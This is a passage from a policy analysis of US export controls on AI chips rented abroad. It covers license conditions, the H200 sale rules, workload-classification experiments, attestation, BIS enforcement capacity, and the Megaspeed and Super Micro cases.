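China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is a more direct obstacle. It forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, foreign countries' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organizations, and it lets an injured Chinese company sue for damages in a Chinese court. In May 2025, after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US rules, China's commerce ministry said anyone who enforced or helped enforce the measure might be breaking this law. A tenant suspended for being Chinese could make a similar argument against the data center.

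How much this matters depends on what the operator has to lose in China. A Malaysian company with no staff, assets or suppliers there can mostly ignore a Chinese judgment, but a global cloud company with offices in Shanghai can't. Lawyers can leave China out of the clause by letting the operator suspend access whenever it lacks a license it needs, but a Chinese court could still look at who lost access and why. The Chinese government has not always reacted strongly. When asked about Nvidia's instruction, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of the report and called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment", according to Yeni Şafak.

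### What a license adds

When BIS grants a license, it can approve fewer chips than the applicant wants, limit them to a named site and named users, and require regular reports. It can also require the licensee to allow visits by US officials, and it can later suspend or revoke the license. Breaking a condition violates the EAR, so BIS can seek penalties without proving a financial loss. BIS can use these powers even if the operator doesn't want to enforce its own terms against a valuable customer.

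If a Johor operator applied for a license to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, BIS could approve that number for one year, forbid resale and require quarterly reports on how many chips the customer used. If the operator supplied 1,200 instead, its own billing records would show the breach. It is still unclear whether BIS will grant licenses on such terms or mostly refuse.

Licenses still depend on contracts. The license holder must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them, and it normally writes those conditions into its agreements. When no license is needed, BIS relies only on contracts and notices, such as the required warning to recipients about later changes of use.

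### The conditions on H200 sales

The best recent example of detailed conditions is the January 2026 policy on selling H200s and similar chips to China. President Trump announced the easing on December 8, 2025, and the policy took effect on January 15, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington. BIS will review an application case by case only if the exporter meets the conditions. Otherwise, BIS still presumes that it will deny the application.

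| Condition | What it controls | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of shipments of the same product to US customers for use in the US | Total quantity | The chip maker |
| An independent US laboratory must test the chips | What the chips can do | The laboratory |
| The buyer must check its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users | Who logs in | The buyer in China |
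| The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users | What BIS knows about users | The exporter, relying on the buyer |

The first three conditions come from the policy text in the Federal Register (2026) or from the law firms' accounts, and the last comes from Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Exporters must also show that the sales won't leave US customers short of chips or take factory capacity away from them.

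The volume cap is the easiest condition to check, because chip makers know what they ship. If the nearly 900,000 chips that BIS had approved for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026 had all been H200s and had shipped, Nvidia would have needed to sell at least 1.8 million H200s to US customers. But the cap limits the whole country's purchases of a product, so it does not restrict what any one buyer does with its share. The reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer does more to restrict individual buyers, although it is about 99 times the number of H200s that a foreign operator can rent to restricted companies without a license.

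The laboratory test, an unusual condition, must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan enter the country and face a 25 percent tariff before going on to China. This has the useful side effect of creating US customs records for shipments that would otherwise leave none. Policy Risk says the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the companies involved. The test confirms that the chips match the application, but it can't show who will use them.

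Two of the conditions concern remote users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter must confirm that banned users will not access the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The company that receives the chips in China, typically the customer or a distributor, must screen its own customers, particularly for companies on US lists or with links to foreign militaries. The list of remote users prepared for BIS covers those in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or with an ultimate parent there. Policy Risk adds that exporters must verify the buyer's physical security and its restrictions on cloud services, including limits on transferring model weights.

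These questions are sensible, but the buyer supplies the answers. A Chinese cloud company has to find and exclude customers linked to the Chinese military, even though Chinese law forbids helping with foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese organizations. The Chinese government might tolerate this to get the chips, but it could stop doing so without telling BIS. US officials also need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to visit a site. A list of intended users covers only those planned at the time of the application, and a cloud company with thousands of customers will have new ones within weeks.

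BIS also loses much of its leverage on delivery, since revoking a license stops only the chips that haven't shipped.

Despite their weaknesses, the H200 conditions can give BIS more information than it gets about rentals below the 12 million limit, which operators don't have to report.

### Preapproved data centers

BIS has now abolished another model, validated end user status. BIS approved companies in advance so that suppliers could ship to them without a separate license each time. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened this status to data centers, with the aim of getting chips quickly and reliably to trusted operators.

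The approach offered operators fast deliveries in return for supervision. A company would open its security plans to BIS and could lose its status if it broke the terms. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the guidelines as they stood in August 2026. They called for a track record or a credible plan on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, as well as compliance with US export law and respect for human rights. BIS could judge an operator before the chips arrived, which is easier than investigating a tenant afterward.

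The AI Diffusion Rule divided the program into two statuses. Universal status let companies from the US and certain allied countries build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries under one authorization. National status let companies from other countries build in specified places, up to a specified size. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country, so a company with 400,000 H100s could have installed up to 28,000 in Malaysia. Companies with either status had to report to BIS.

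Location caps like these would have limited the supply of chips for rent in Southeast Asia, but they would not have controlled who rented them, because a customer could still have deceived an approved operator. BIS's advantage would have been that it could question a single company with a global business at stake. It used that kind of leverage in August 2025, when it gave 120 days' notice that it would withdraw the older validated status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China.

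BIS abolished the data center program on November 19, 2026, along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing system. The general validated end-user program remains, according to National Law Review (2026). There is little public evidence of how well the data center version worked, so it is hard to say how much was lost. A data center that needs a license now has to apply under the ordinary procedure. One that stays below 12 million aggregate TPP in an unlisted country may never deal with BIS, in which case the only conditions on its tenants are those in its own contracts.

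## Can a provider tell training, fine-tuning and inference apart?

A provider can usually tell training from inference without reading any customer data, because the two kinds of work use the chips differently. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers did this with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, though on no more than eight chips at a time. Telling a large training run from fine-tuning depends mostly on how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize. In neither experiment did researchers report results for recommender systems, the one kind of work that the remote-access rule excludes from its limit.

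### Why the difference matters in law

The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP is the same for every use, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s exceeds it whether it runs a chatbot or trains a model. The stated aim is narrower, since BIS says in the rule's summary that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips.

BIS's May 2025 policy statement covered a specific use, training models for companies from embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a foreign company could be added to the Entity List if it trained a model for one of these companies and the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider therefore had to know whether its customers were training models.

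Under the remote-access rule, a provider mainly needs to tell these workloads apart when it wants to claim the exclusion for recommender systems, or when a Singapore customer may be training a model for a company in Beijing. Measurements can show that the Singapore company is training a model, but not who the model is for. If BIS starts granting inference-only licenses, somebody will also have to check that the customer does no training.

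Monitoring creates a legal risk for the provider, because if its own logs show months of what looks like training, it will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the training. Some providers may prefer not to monitor, although BIS can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

### What a provider can measure

Any provider can see a customer's rental records, electricity use and internet traffic. The switches that connect the servers also count the data passing between them, and the provider can measure how much the customer reads from storage and writes to it. None of this requires opening the customer's files.

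Memory use and chip activity are harder for the provider of a bare server to get. The chip records both, but software normally reads them through the operating system, which the customer controls. Many servers have a small management computer that separately reports the chips' power use and temperature, so the provider may still get those two figures.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and others, treated classifying a customer's work and adding up its computing as separate tasks. Adding up the computing is much easier and sometimes makes classification unnecessary. For example, if a customer rented 300 H100s for a week and ran them nonstop at their peak 8-bit speed, they would do 3.6 × 10²³ operations, about a ninth of what DeepSeek used for the main stage of V3's training. The customer could not have trained a model like V3 on those chips that week, but could easily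 have fine-tuned one, since the chips provided 50,400 chip-hours and V3's post-training took only 5,000.

### The pattern each kind of work leaves

| Work | Chips and time | Power | Traffic between chips | Storage and internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Hundreds or thousands together, for weeks or months | High, with a short dip at each update | Heavy, in regular bursts | Saves the whole model at intervals, little internet traffic |
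| Fine-tuning | One chip to a few hundred, for hours or days | Like training | Like training, among fewer chips | Loads a finished model, saves a changed one |
| Reinforcement learning | Several groups with different jobs, for days or weeks | A mixture | New versions of the model go from one group to the others | Little internet traffic |
| Inference for the public | Groups that work separately, for as long as the service runs | Rises and falls with demand | Mostly within each group | Constant small exchanges with users |

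For each batch of training data, the chips run the model forward to get its predictions, work backward to calculate how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. Inference needs only the first step. The update is limited more by memory speed than by calculation speed, so the chip's power use briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this drop helped most in recognizing training.

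The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as the forward pass alone for the same number of tokens, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. A provider can't apply that ratio directly because it doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed, but the ratio means a customer can't make training look exactly like inference without some sacrifice.

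Power use cycles more slowly when large models are trained. In a training run like V3's, 757 H100s would need nearly a minute for each batch. A monitor that sampled the power for five seconds would usually miss the update, and would have to record for several minutes to capture the pattern.

Reinforcement learning combines inference, which produces attempts at a task, with training, which adjusts the model. In the INTELLECT-2 run, about four fifths of the computing would have looked like inference to a provider that examined each chip separately. A provider can get better clues from the whole cluster. The chips that adjust the model keep sending new versions to the chips that produce the attempts, whereas a public chatbot may run the same model for weeks. The cluster also generates a great deal of text that never leaves the data center, but so does a company that uses one model to write training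 data for another.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, using up to eight chips at once. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. They read nine counters that the chips already keep once a second, covering power, temperature, memory, processor activity, clock speeds and traffic to the rest of the server. They used a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees, to decide whether each 30-second stretch was training.

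The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 percent when the classifier was built from eight of the nine chip models and tested on the ninth. A classifier built from a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data center chips, so a provider would need examples from a range of hardware.

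Even a 3 percent error rate can produce many false flags, because most customers of a large cloud are probably not training models. Suppose 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training and the published rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would correctly flag 49 of the 50, but also 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the flagged jobs would not be training. Averaging over a day instead of 30 seconds should remove some of these errors, but not those from jobs that resemble training all day.

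Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces of the current, sampled ten million times a second. The traces covered 17 published language models, each doing inference and three kinds of fine-tuning, plus 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. Most of the useful information was at low frequencies, and sampling 256 times less often hardly changed the result.

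More detailed measurement can slow a job too much. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system called WAVE, which identified types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but slowed the work by 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so an hour's job would take 13 to 54 hours, which no cloud customer would accept. Reading the ordinary counters adds almost no overhead.

Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's data centers that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. This makes it more likely that the results of the two 2026 experiments carry over to large clusters, though neither experiment tested one.

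### What the experiments leave open

Both teams counted fine-tuning as training. Gargiulo and Kulp's training traces all came from fine-tuning or variations on it, on models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, which fit on one chip. So there is good evidence that a provider can detect that a customer is updating a model, but almost none that it can tell from the signal alone whether the model is new. To determine that, it would have to rely on the size and length of the job, and on whether the customer began by loading a finished model from storage.

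Small jobs are the hardest to tell apart. An engineer testing a training program for ten minutes may look the same to a provider as a company adapting a small model to its own documents. Unusual patterns can also have ordinary explanations. A bank may process a year's contracts overnight, which is inference without the daily cycle of a public service. A weather model can keep thousands of chips exchanging data in regular steps for days, as AI training can.

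Encrypted computing on newer chips hides more from the provider, because a customer can keep its data encrypted everywhere outside the chip and the protected part of the server. In this mode, the provider can't read the customer's memory, and detailed profiling of the chip is normally off. The provider can still measure electricity use and the volume of network traffic, which is enough to tell a busy cluster from an idle one and often to recognize a large training run.

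A customer who sets out to disguise training can make any of these classifiers less accurate, usually at some cost in speed.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe also needs access to the chip's own power cable. Providers have physical access to their own servers, but the H200 in the experiment was a separate card, and the chips in most large clusters sit on a shared board without such a cable. Testing the method on those chips would require finding another place to measure and repeating the experiment there.

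### Privacy and trade secrets

The nine counters contain no model weights, training data or program code, and Rahman and Tajdari see this as an answer to the main objection to monitoring a shared cloud. They are largely right about the counters, since a record that a chip used 600 watts at noon doesn't reveal what a customer asked a chatbot.

Finer measurements, such as those from a probe that samples millions of times a second, are more likely to expose information that customers want to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from the way certain models route it internally. One remedy is for the monitor to calculate the few features the classifier needs and then delete the raw recording.

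Even coarse records can reveal trade secrets. A power log shows when a company began a large training run, how many chips it used and when the run ended. A competitor could use this to guess the date of the company's next release. Some cloud companies develop their own models, so the provider may be that competitor. A customer could reasonably want an outside auditor to hold the records, or the provider to keep only a daily label for each job.

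The objection is strongest against monitoring every customer continuously. If a provider monitored only tenants renting several hundred chips, nearly all its customers would be unaffected, and those few tenants already expect to work closely with their supplier. Monitoring is also much easier to justify when a customer is asking for special treatment, such as when the provider claims the recommender exclusion on its behalf.

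### Attestation

With attestation, the provider uses a statement from the customer or a report from the hardware to learn what ran, so it doesn't have to infer it. In the simplest version, a company officer signs a statement about the use, and an auditor can inspect the supporting records. This costs little and lets an honest company explain unusual patterns, but it depends on the signer's honesty.

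Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts inside a processor. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. An auditor who has reviewed the program knows what the fingerprint should be, so the provider and BIS would learn only that the fingerprints match, without seeing the code. Nvidia's recent data center chips can already sign statements about their own firmware and settings, and server processors from Intel and AMD can sign statements about the software of a virtual machine.

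A matching fingerprint proves which program started, but it may reveal little about the program's purpose. General-purpose AI software can train a chatbot or rank videos, depending on the files the customer gives it. To confirm the purpose, the auditor would have to review a program that can do only the permitted job and include the model files in the fingerprint. The fingerprint would then change with every model update, which is awkward for a company that updates its model every day.

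The measurements need similar protection if the auditor doesn't trust the company that runs the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could report made-up readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs three safeguards against this. The monitor must read the counters in a way the operator can't alter, the readings must be signed so that nobody can replace them in transit, and the hardware must verify the monitoring software.

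Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that GPUs expose little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and looks for signals that remain usable when both the server and the chip might be compromised. The method tracks how the chip's timing and memory delays change when other work competes for it. This gives an outsider some evidence that a chip is busy, but falls well short of showing whether it is training, fine-tuning or running inference.

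### Did 1,000 chips run only a recommender?

Suppose an operator in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese short-video company, which says it uses them only to choose the next video for each viewer. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000, so the operator needs a license unless the exclusion applies. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, but the report would not prove what the chips ran. The reporting instructions may change, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

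The auditor has to establish what kind of model the company is training, because a classifier that detects training would also flag companies that are honestly running recommender systems. Video companies, for example, constantly retrain their ranking models on what viewers have just watched.

A check would start with a list of the chips by serial number and the operator's own record of every job run on them. Over 90 days, 1,000 chips provide 2.16 million chip-hours. That is less than DeepSeek used to train V3, so even if every record were false, the operator could not have trained a similar model from scratch in that time with DeepSeek's methods. Fine-tuning is much harder to rule out. If the records left 1 percent of the time unexplained, those 21,600 chip-hours would be enough to repeat V3's post-training four times.

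The auditor would then read the program and check its output, which should be scores or a list of existing videos. A language model anywhere in the system would be a problem. WilmerHale says the definition leaves out any system designed or used to generate new content, while Legal 500 says the exclusion does not cover systems "incorporating generative models". Suppose the company uses a language model to describe each new video, and only the ranking program reads the descriptions. The cluster would fail on Legal 500's reading and probably on WilmerHale's, since the descriptions are new text. The company would be safer running that model on chips that count toward the limit.

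The auditor can then check whether the reported work matches the chips' activity. Suppose the company reports 15 billion ranking requests a day, and one H100 handles 500 a second in a test the auditor watches. Serving the requests would take 347 chips on average and perhaps 694 at the busiest hour, leaving 306 for retraining. Many of the 694 should be nearly idle at night, so if power meters show them working hard at 4 a.m., the company has to explain what they are doing. The auditor can also check the operator's internet records, since 15 billion requests at 10 kilobytes each would move 150 terabytes a day.

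Finally, the auditor would want to compare what is running with the program it reviewed. Spot checks are good at catching a lasting violation. If a forbidden job ran 5 percent of the time, 50 checks at random moments would have a 92 percent chance of catching it. But the 1,000 chips together could repeat V3's post-training in five hours, and the same 50 checks would have only about an 11 percent chance of catching that.

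With job records, power data and spot checks, the auditor could reasonably accept that nobody had trained a large language model on the cluster. To accept that the cluster had run only a recommender system, the auditor would need a signed record of every program that started on every chip, with no gap longer than an hour or two. The auditor would also need assurance that none of the approved programs could do anything else.

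## How is a breach abroad found and punished?

BIS mostly learns of breaches abroad from other people's records, and it has very few officers overseas to check them. Its most effective threat against a foreign data center is cutting off its supply of new chips, because a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. BIS can take a long time to act on a suspicion. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia servers, in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 23, 2026.

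### The first sign

Suppose an operator in Osaka has 5,000 H100s and rents 1,200 of them to a Chinese company without a license. Trade data can help catch smugglers, but it would not reveal this rental, because the chips arrived legally and never leave the building. The monthly reports that suppliers now send BIS would not help either, because they cover only sales to US-headquartered buyers in the five newly listed countries. Even for a US cloud company in Johor, BIS would learn from the reports who bought the chips and where they went, but not who rents them.

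The operator's staff are the most likely to know about a breach, because engineers set up the customer's accounts and accountants see who pays. Any of them could send BIS a tip, as could a competitor that lost the contract. But an employee in Japan would be risking their job by reporting something that may be legal under Japanese law.

Suppliers hold the next best records. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A company that buys through a distributor can therefore come under review before any official contacts it. In the Osaka case, the server maker's files should show how many chips the operator has and what it said about its customers.

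Journalists have uncovered much of what the public knows about Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia, partly from company filings and trade records that BIS could read too. BIS has also urged companies to report their own violations.

BIS can then send an officer to do an end-use check, which *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026) describes as the way BIS verifies that buyers use controlled items in line with their licenses and the EAR. The officer can count servers and compare serial numbers with the supplier's records, which works well for detecting missing chips. To find an unlicensed rental, the officer would need the operator's contracts and billing records. Foreign governments can also refuse or delay visits.

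### Agents and money

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to reporting by The Atlantic cited in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives a higher figure of 25 export control officers abroad, perhaps because it includes unfilled posts. These officers cover all controlled goods, and Malaysia alone has 55 approved data center projects in operation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

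The Atlantic also reported that three or four BIS agents at a time had been guarding the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. It is not known whether the assignments harmed any chip case. On November 20, 2026, the department's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The enforcement budget would grow from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, which reports testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The money would pay for 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad. Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick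 urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Congress had not approved the request by late November.

More money may not help quickly, since BIS would have to recruit and train a force larger than the one it has now. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

### The penalties and whom they reach

Under ECRA, the export control law, a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent, up to twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater.

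| Measure | What it does | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Prison or a fine | People whom US authorities can arrest or extradite, and companies with US assets |
| Civil penalty | A fine | In practice, companies with US assets or business to protect |
| Denial order | Bars a company from dealing in anything subject to the EAR | Any company that needs US-controlled goods |
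| "Is informed" letter | Tells a company that particular shipments need a license | Usually the supplier |
| Entity List | Requires a license for shipments to a named organization | Any foreign organization that needs US-controlled goods |

BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing if it thinks a violation is imminent. The order normally lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. BIS can also send a letter telling one supplier to stop shipping to one customer, without announcing it.

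The penalties BIS imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq, and Kessler said administrative penalties had already doubled in 2026. A few large settlements account for much of this. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, and the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million. Both have large US businesses, and neither case concerned a data center, so the totals are weak evidence that BIS could collect from an operator in Johor.

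BIS must find a violation and bring a case within five years, so the deadline is late 2028 for chips shipped just after the headquarters test took effect in November 2023. BIS's head of enforcement has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years.

### What a foreign operator has to lose

Suppose a Malaysian company with no US assets rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company without a license. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental earns about $14 million a year. If the chips are worth $25,000 each, the maximum civil penalty for transferring them is $40 million. But the company can ignore the fine, because courts in most countries won't enforce another country's penalties. Its directors may have to avoid traveling to the United States. Extradition would be difficult because it normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and renting out computing power to a Chinese company is not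 generally a crime in Malaysia.

A listing is a much better deterrent than the fine, because the company would be risking its whole business for $14 million a year. Its 5,000 chips earn up to $88 million a year in total, and that income will fall as customers move to newer chips. A listed company can't lawfully buy the newer chips, or replacements for broken ones, without a license that BIS will probably refuse. Its lenders may also worry about being repaid.

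The threat of being put on the Entity List is weaker for a company that doesn't plan to buy more chips. Some firms may exist to serve one tenant for one five-year lease, after which the owners can start again under another name. Listing also doesn't freeze a company's bank accounts, as Treasury sanctions can, or switch off the chips it already has.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. Even at $50,000 a chip, about twice the price of an H100, $4.6 billion would buy 92,000 chips. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals, which may include equipment that never arrived.

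Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. In October 2026, Megaspeed was still building a large data center at Kota Tinggi, in Johor. It also has a Thai subsidiary and an affiliate called PT Megaspeed International. Some reports place that affiliate in Malaysia, but Malaysia says it is not Malaysian, and "PT" usually marks an Indonesian company.

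Alibaba was a lender as well as a customer. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix in 2024, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. A supplier that checked only Speedmatrix's shareholders would have missed this connection, which was visible in corporate filings.

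Commerce says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation but had not announced charges by late November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

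Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after that. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), he also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Nvidia and McGuire could both be right if a subsidiary or distributor bought the chips. Even a sincere private ban has this weakness, since other sellers may not know about it.

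Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List 17 months after the site visit, in the same month that an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's former chief executive became public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the listing for months but Commerce "has the pen". According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Commerce had listed nobody since October 2025, and the government had held off listing more than 100 other flagged companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. This suggests more investigators would not have solved the whole problem.

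The government could list the companies without proving a violation. As The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports, BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips because BIS left out "Footnote 4". This footnote extends an Entity List entry's restrictions to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports BIS's reply that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip is made. BIS has the better argument for chips in class 3A090, because the worldwide foreign direct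 product rule already makes them subject to the EAR. McGuire's point may still hold for weaker chips, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains.

The US government has not said which rules it thinks Megaspeed broke. If the company shipped chips on to China, it is an ordinary smuggling case. But if the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used less than half of each data center, the rentals may have been lawful until November 2026, even under BIS's current reading of the 2023 control. An officer would have needed the customer records, not just a count of the servers, to tell whether the rentals were lawful.

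### Super Micro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, including its co-founder. The prosecutors allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The allegations are unproven.

If the allegations are true, the case shows the limits of relying on suppliers to detect breaches. BIS expects the server maker to question the data center, but those questions are worthless if people inside the server maker are helping the buyer. But smuggling on this scale leaves orders, payments and shipping records for investigators to follow, and a company based in California is easy to bring before a US court. Commerce and Justice say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.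 A foreign operator that quietly rents too many chips to one customer leaves much less evidence and is harder to prosecute.

### What Malaysia does

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export US-origin high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. This helps against smuggling but does not cover a Chinese customer who logs in to a server in Johor. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12, 2026 that he saw no law he could use to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought the chips for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

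On the same day, the minister announced that data centers would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies are behind it. The minister said that some tenants of Malaysian data centers had imported chips and later re-exported them.

The duty will cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Malaysian government expects to put its data center bill to Parliament in 2027, probably after the February deadline for existing operators to get US licenses. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst said most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and those who provide only space and power may know little about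 who uses the chips.

Electricity figures can reveal that a site uses far too little power for the chips it has reported, but they can't give an exact chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, that real use varies, and that chips may be stored temporarily. It concludes that reliable verification would require physical audits or tracking of individual chips.

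Malaysia hardened its position after the US listing, promising to tell data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. In the short term, this could hurt Megaspeed more than the US measure does, because chips can't run without a building and power.

### What Singapore does

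Singapore responded cautiously to the new rule. According to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, its ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and exploring with the US how to give Singapore companies "trusted access". They also said Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws.

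Singapore's own cases depend mainly on whether someone lied. Police there are investigating false declarations about where servers, including some from Super Micro, would go. According to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, they did not find enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false statements when buying servers. They gave her a stern warning for deliberately playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of the company and six other people continues.

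Fraud law is useful against a buyer who invents an end user, but not against a company that openly tells its supplier it will rent chips to Alibaba, unless the supplier then refuses to sell.

The two governments also have to help each other. Singapore has no direct power to search Nvidia's files, and BIS can't question people in Singapore without Singapore's consent. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro. The two countries have since agreed to keep discussing Megaspeed.

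### Can a chip report where it is?

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message quickly. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the longest possible distance is:

distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

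If a server in Singapore gets a correct answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take about 20 milliseconds or more. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer without copying the chip's key.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in, and customers can choose whether to use it, according to Head Topics. A company planning to smuggle chips has no reason to turn it on, and could also disconnect the chips from the internet. The check is therefore most useful if somebody has to follow up when a chip stops responding.

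The Chip Security Act would make location verification mandatory for advanced AI chips and require reports of diversion. Nvidia has opposed such legislation. The bill gained support during the Megaspeed affair but had not become law by late November 2026. Gulf News reported that lawmakers were preparing to attach bipartisan export control bills to the annual defense bill, which may be the Chip Security Act's best chance of passing before the current Congress ends.

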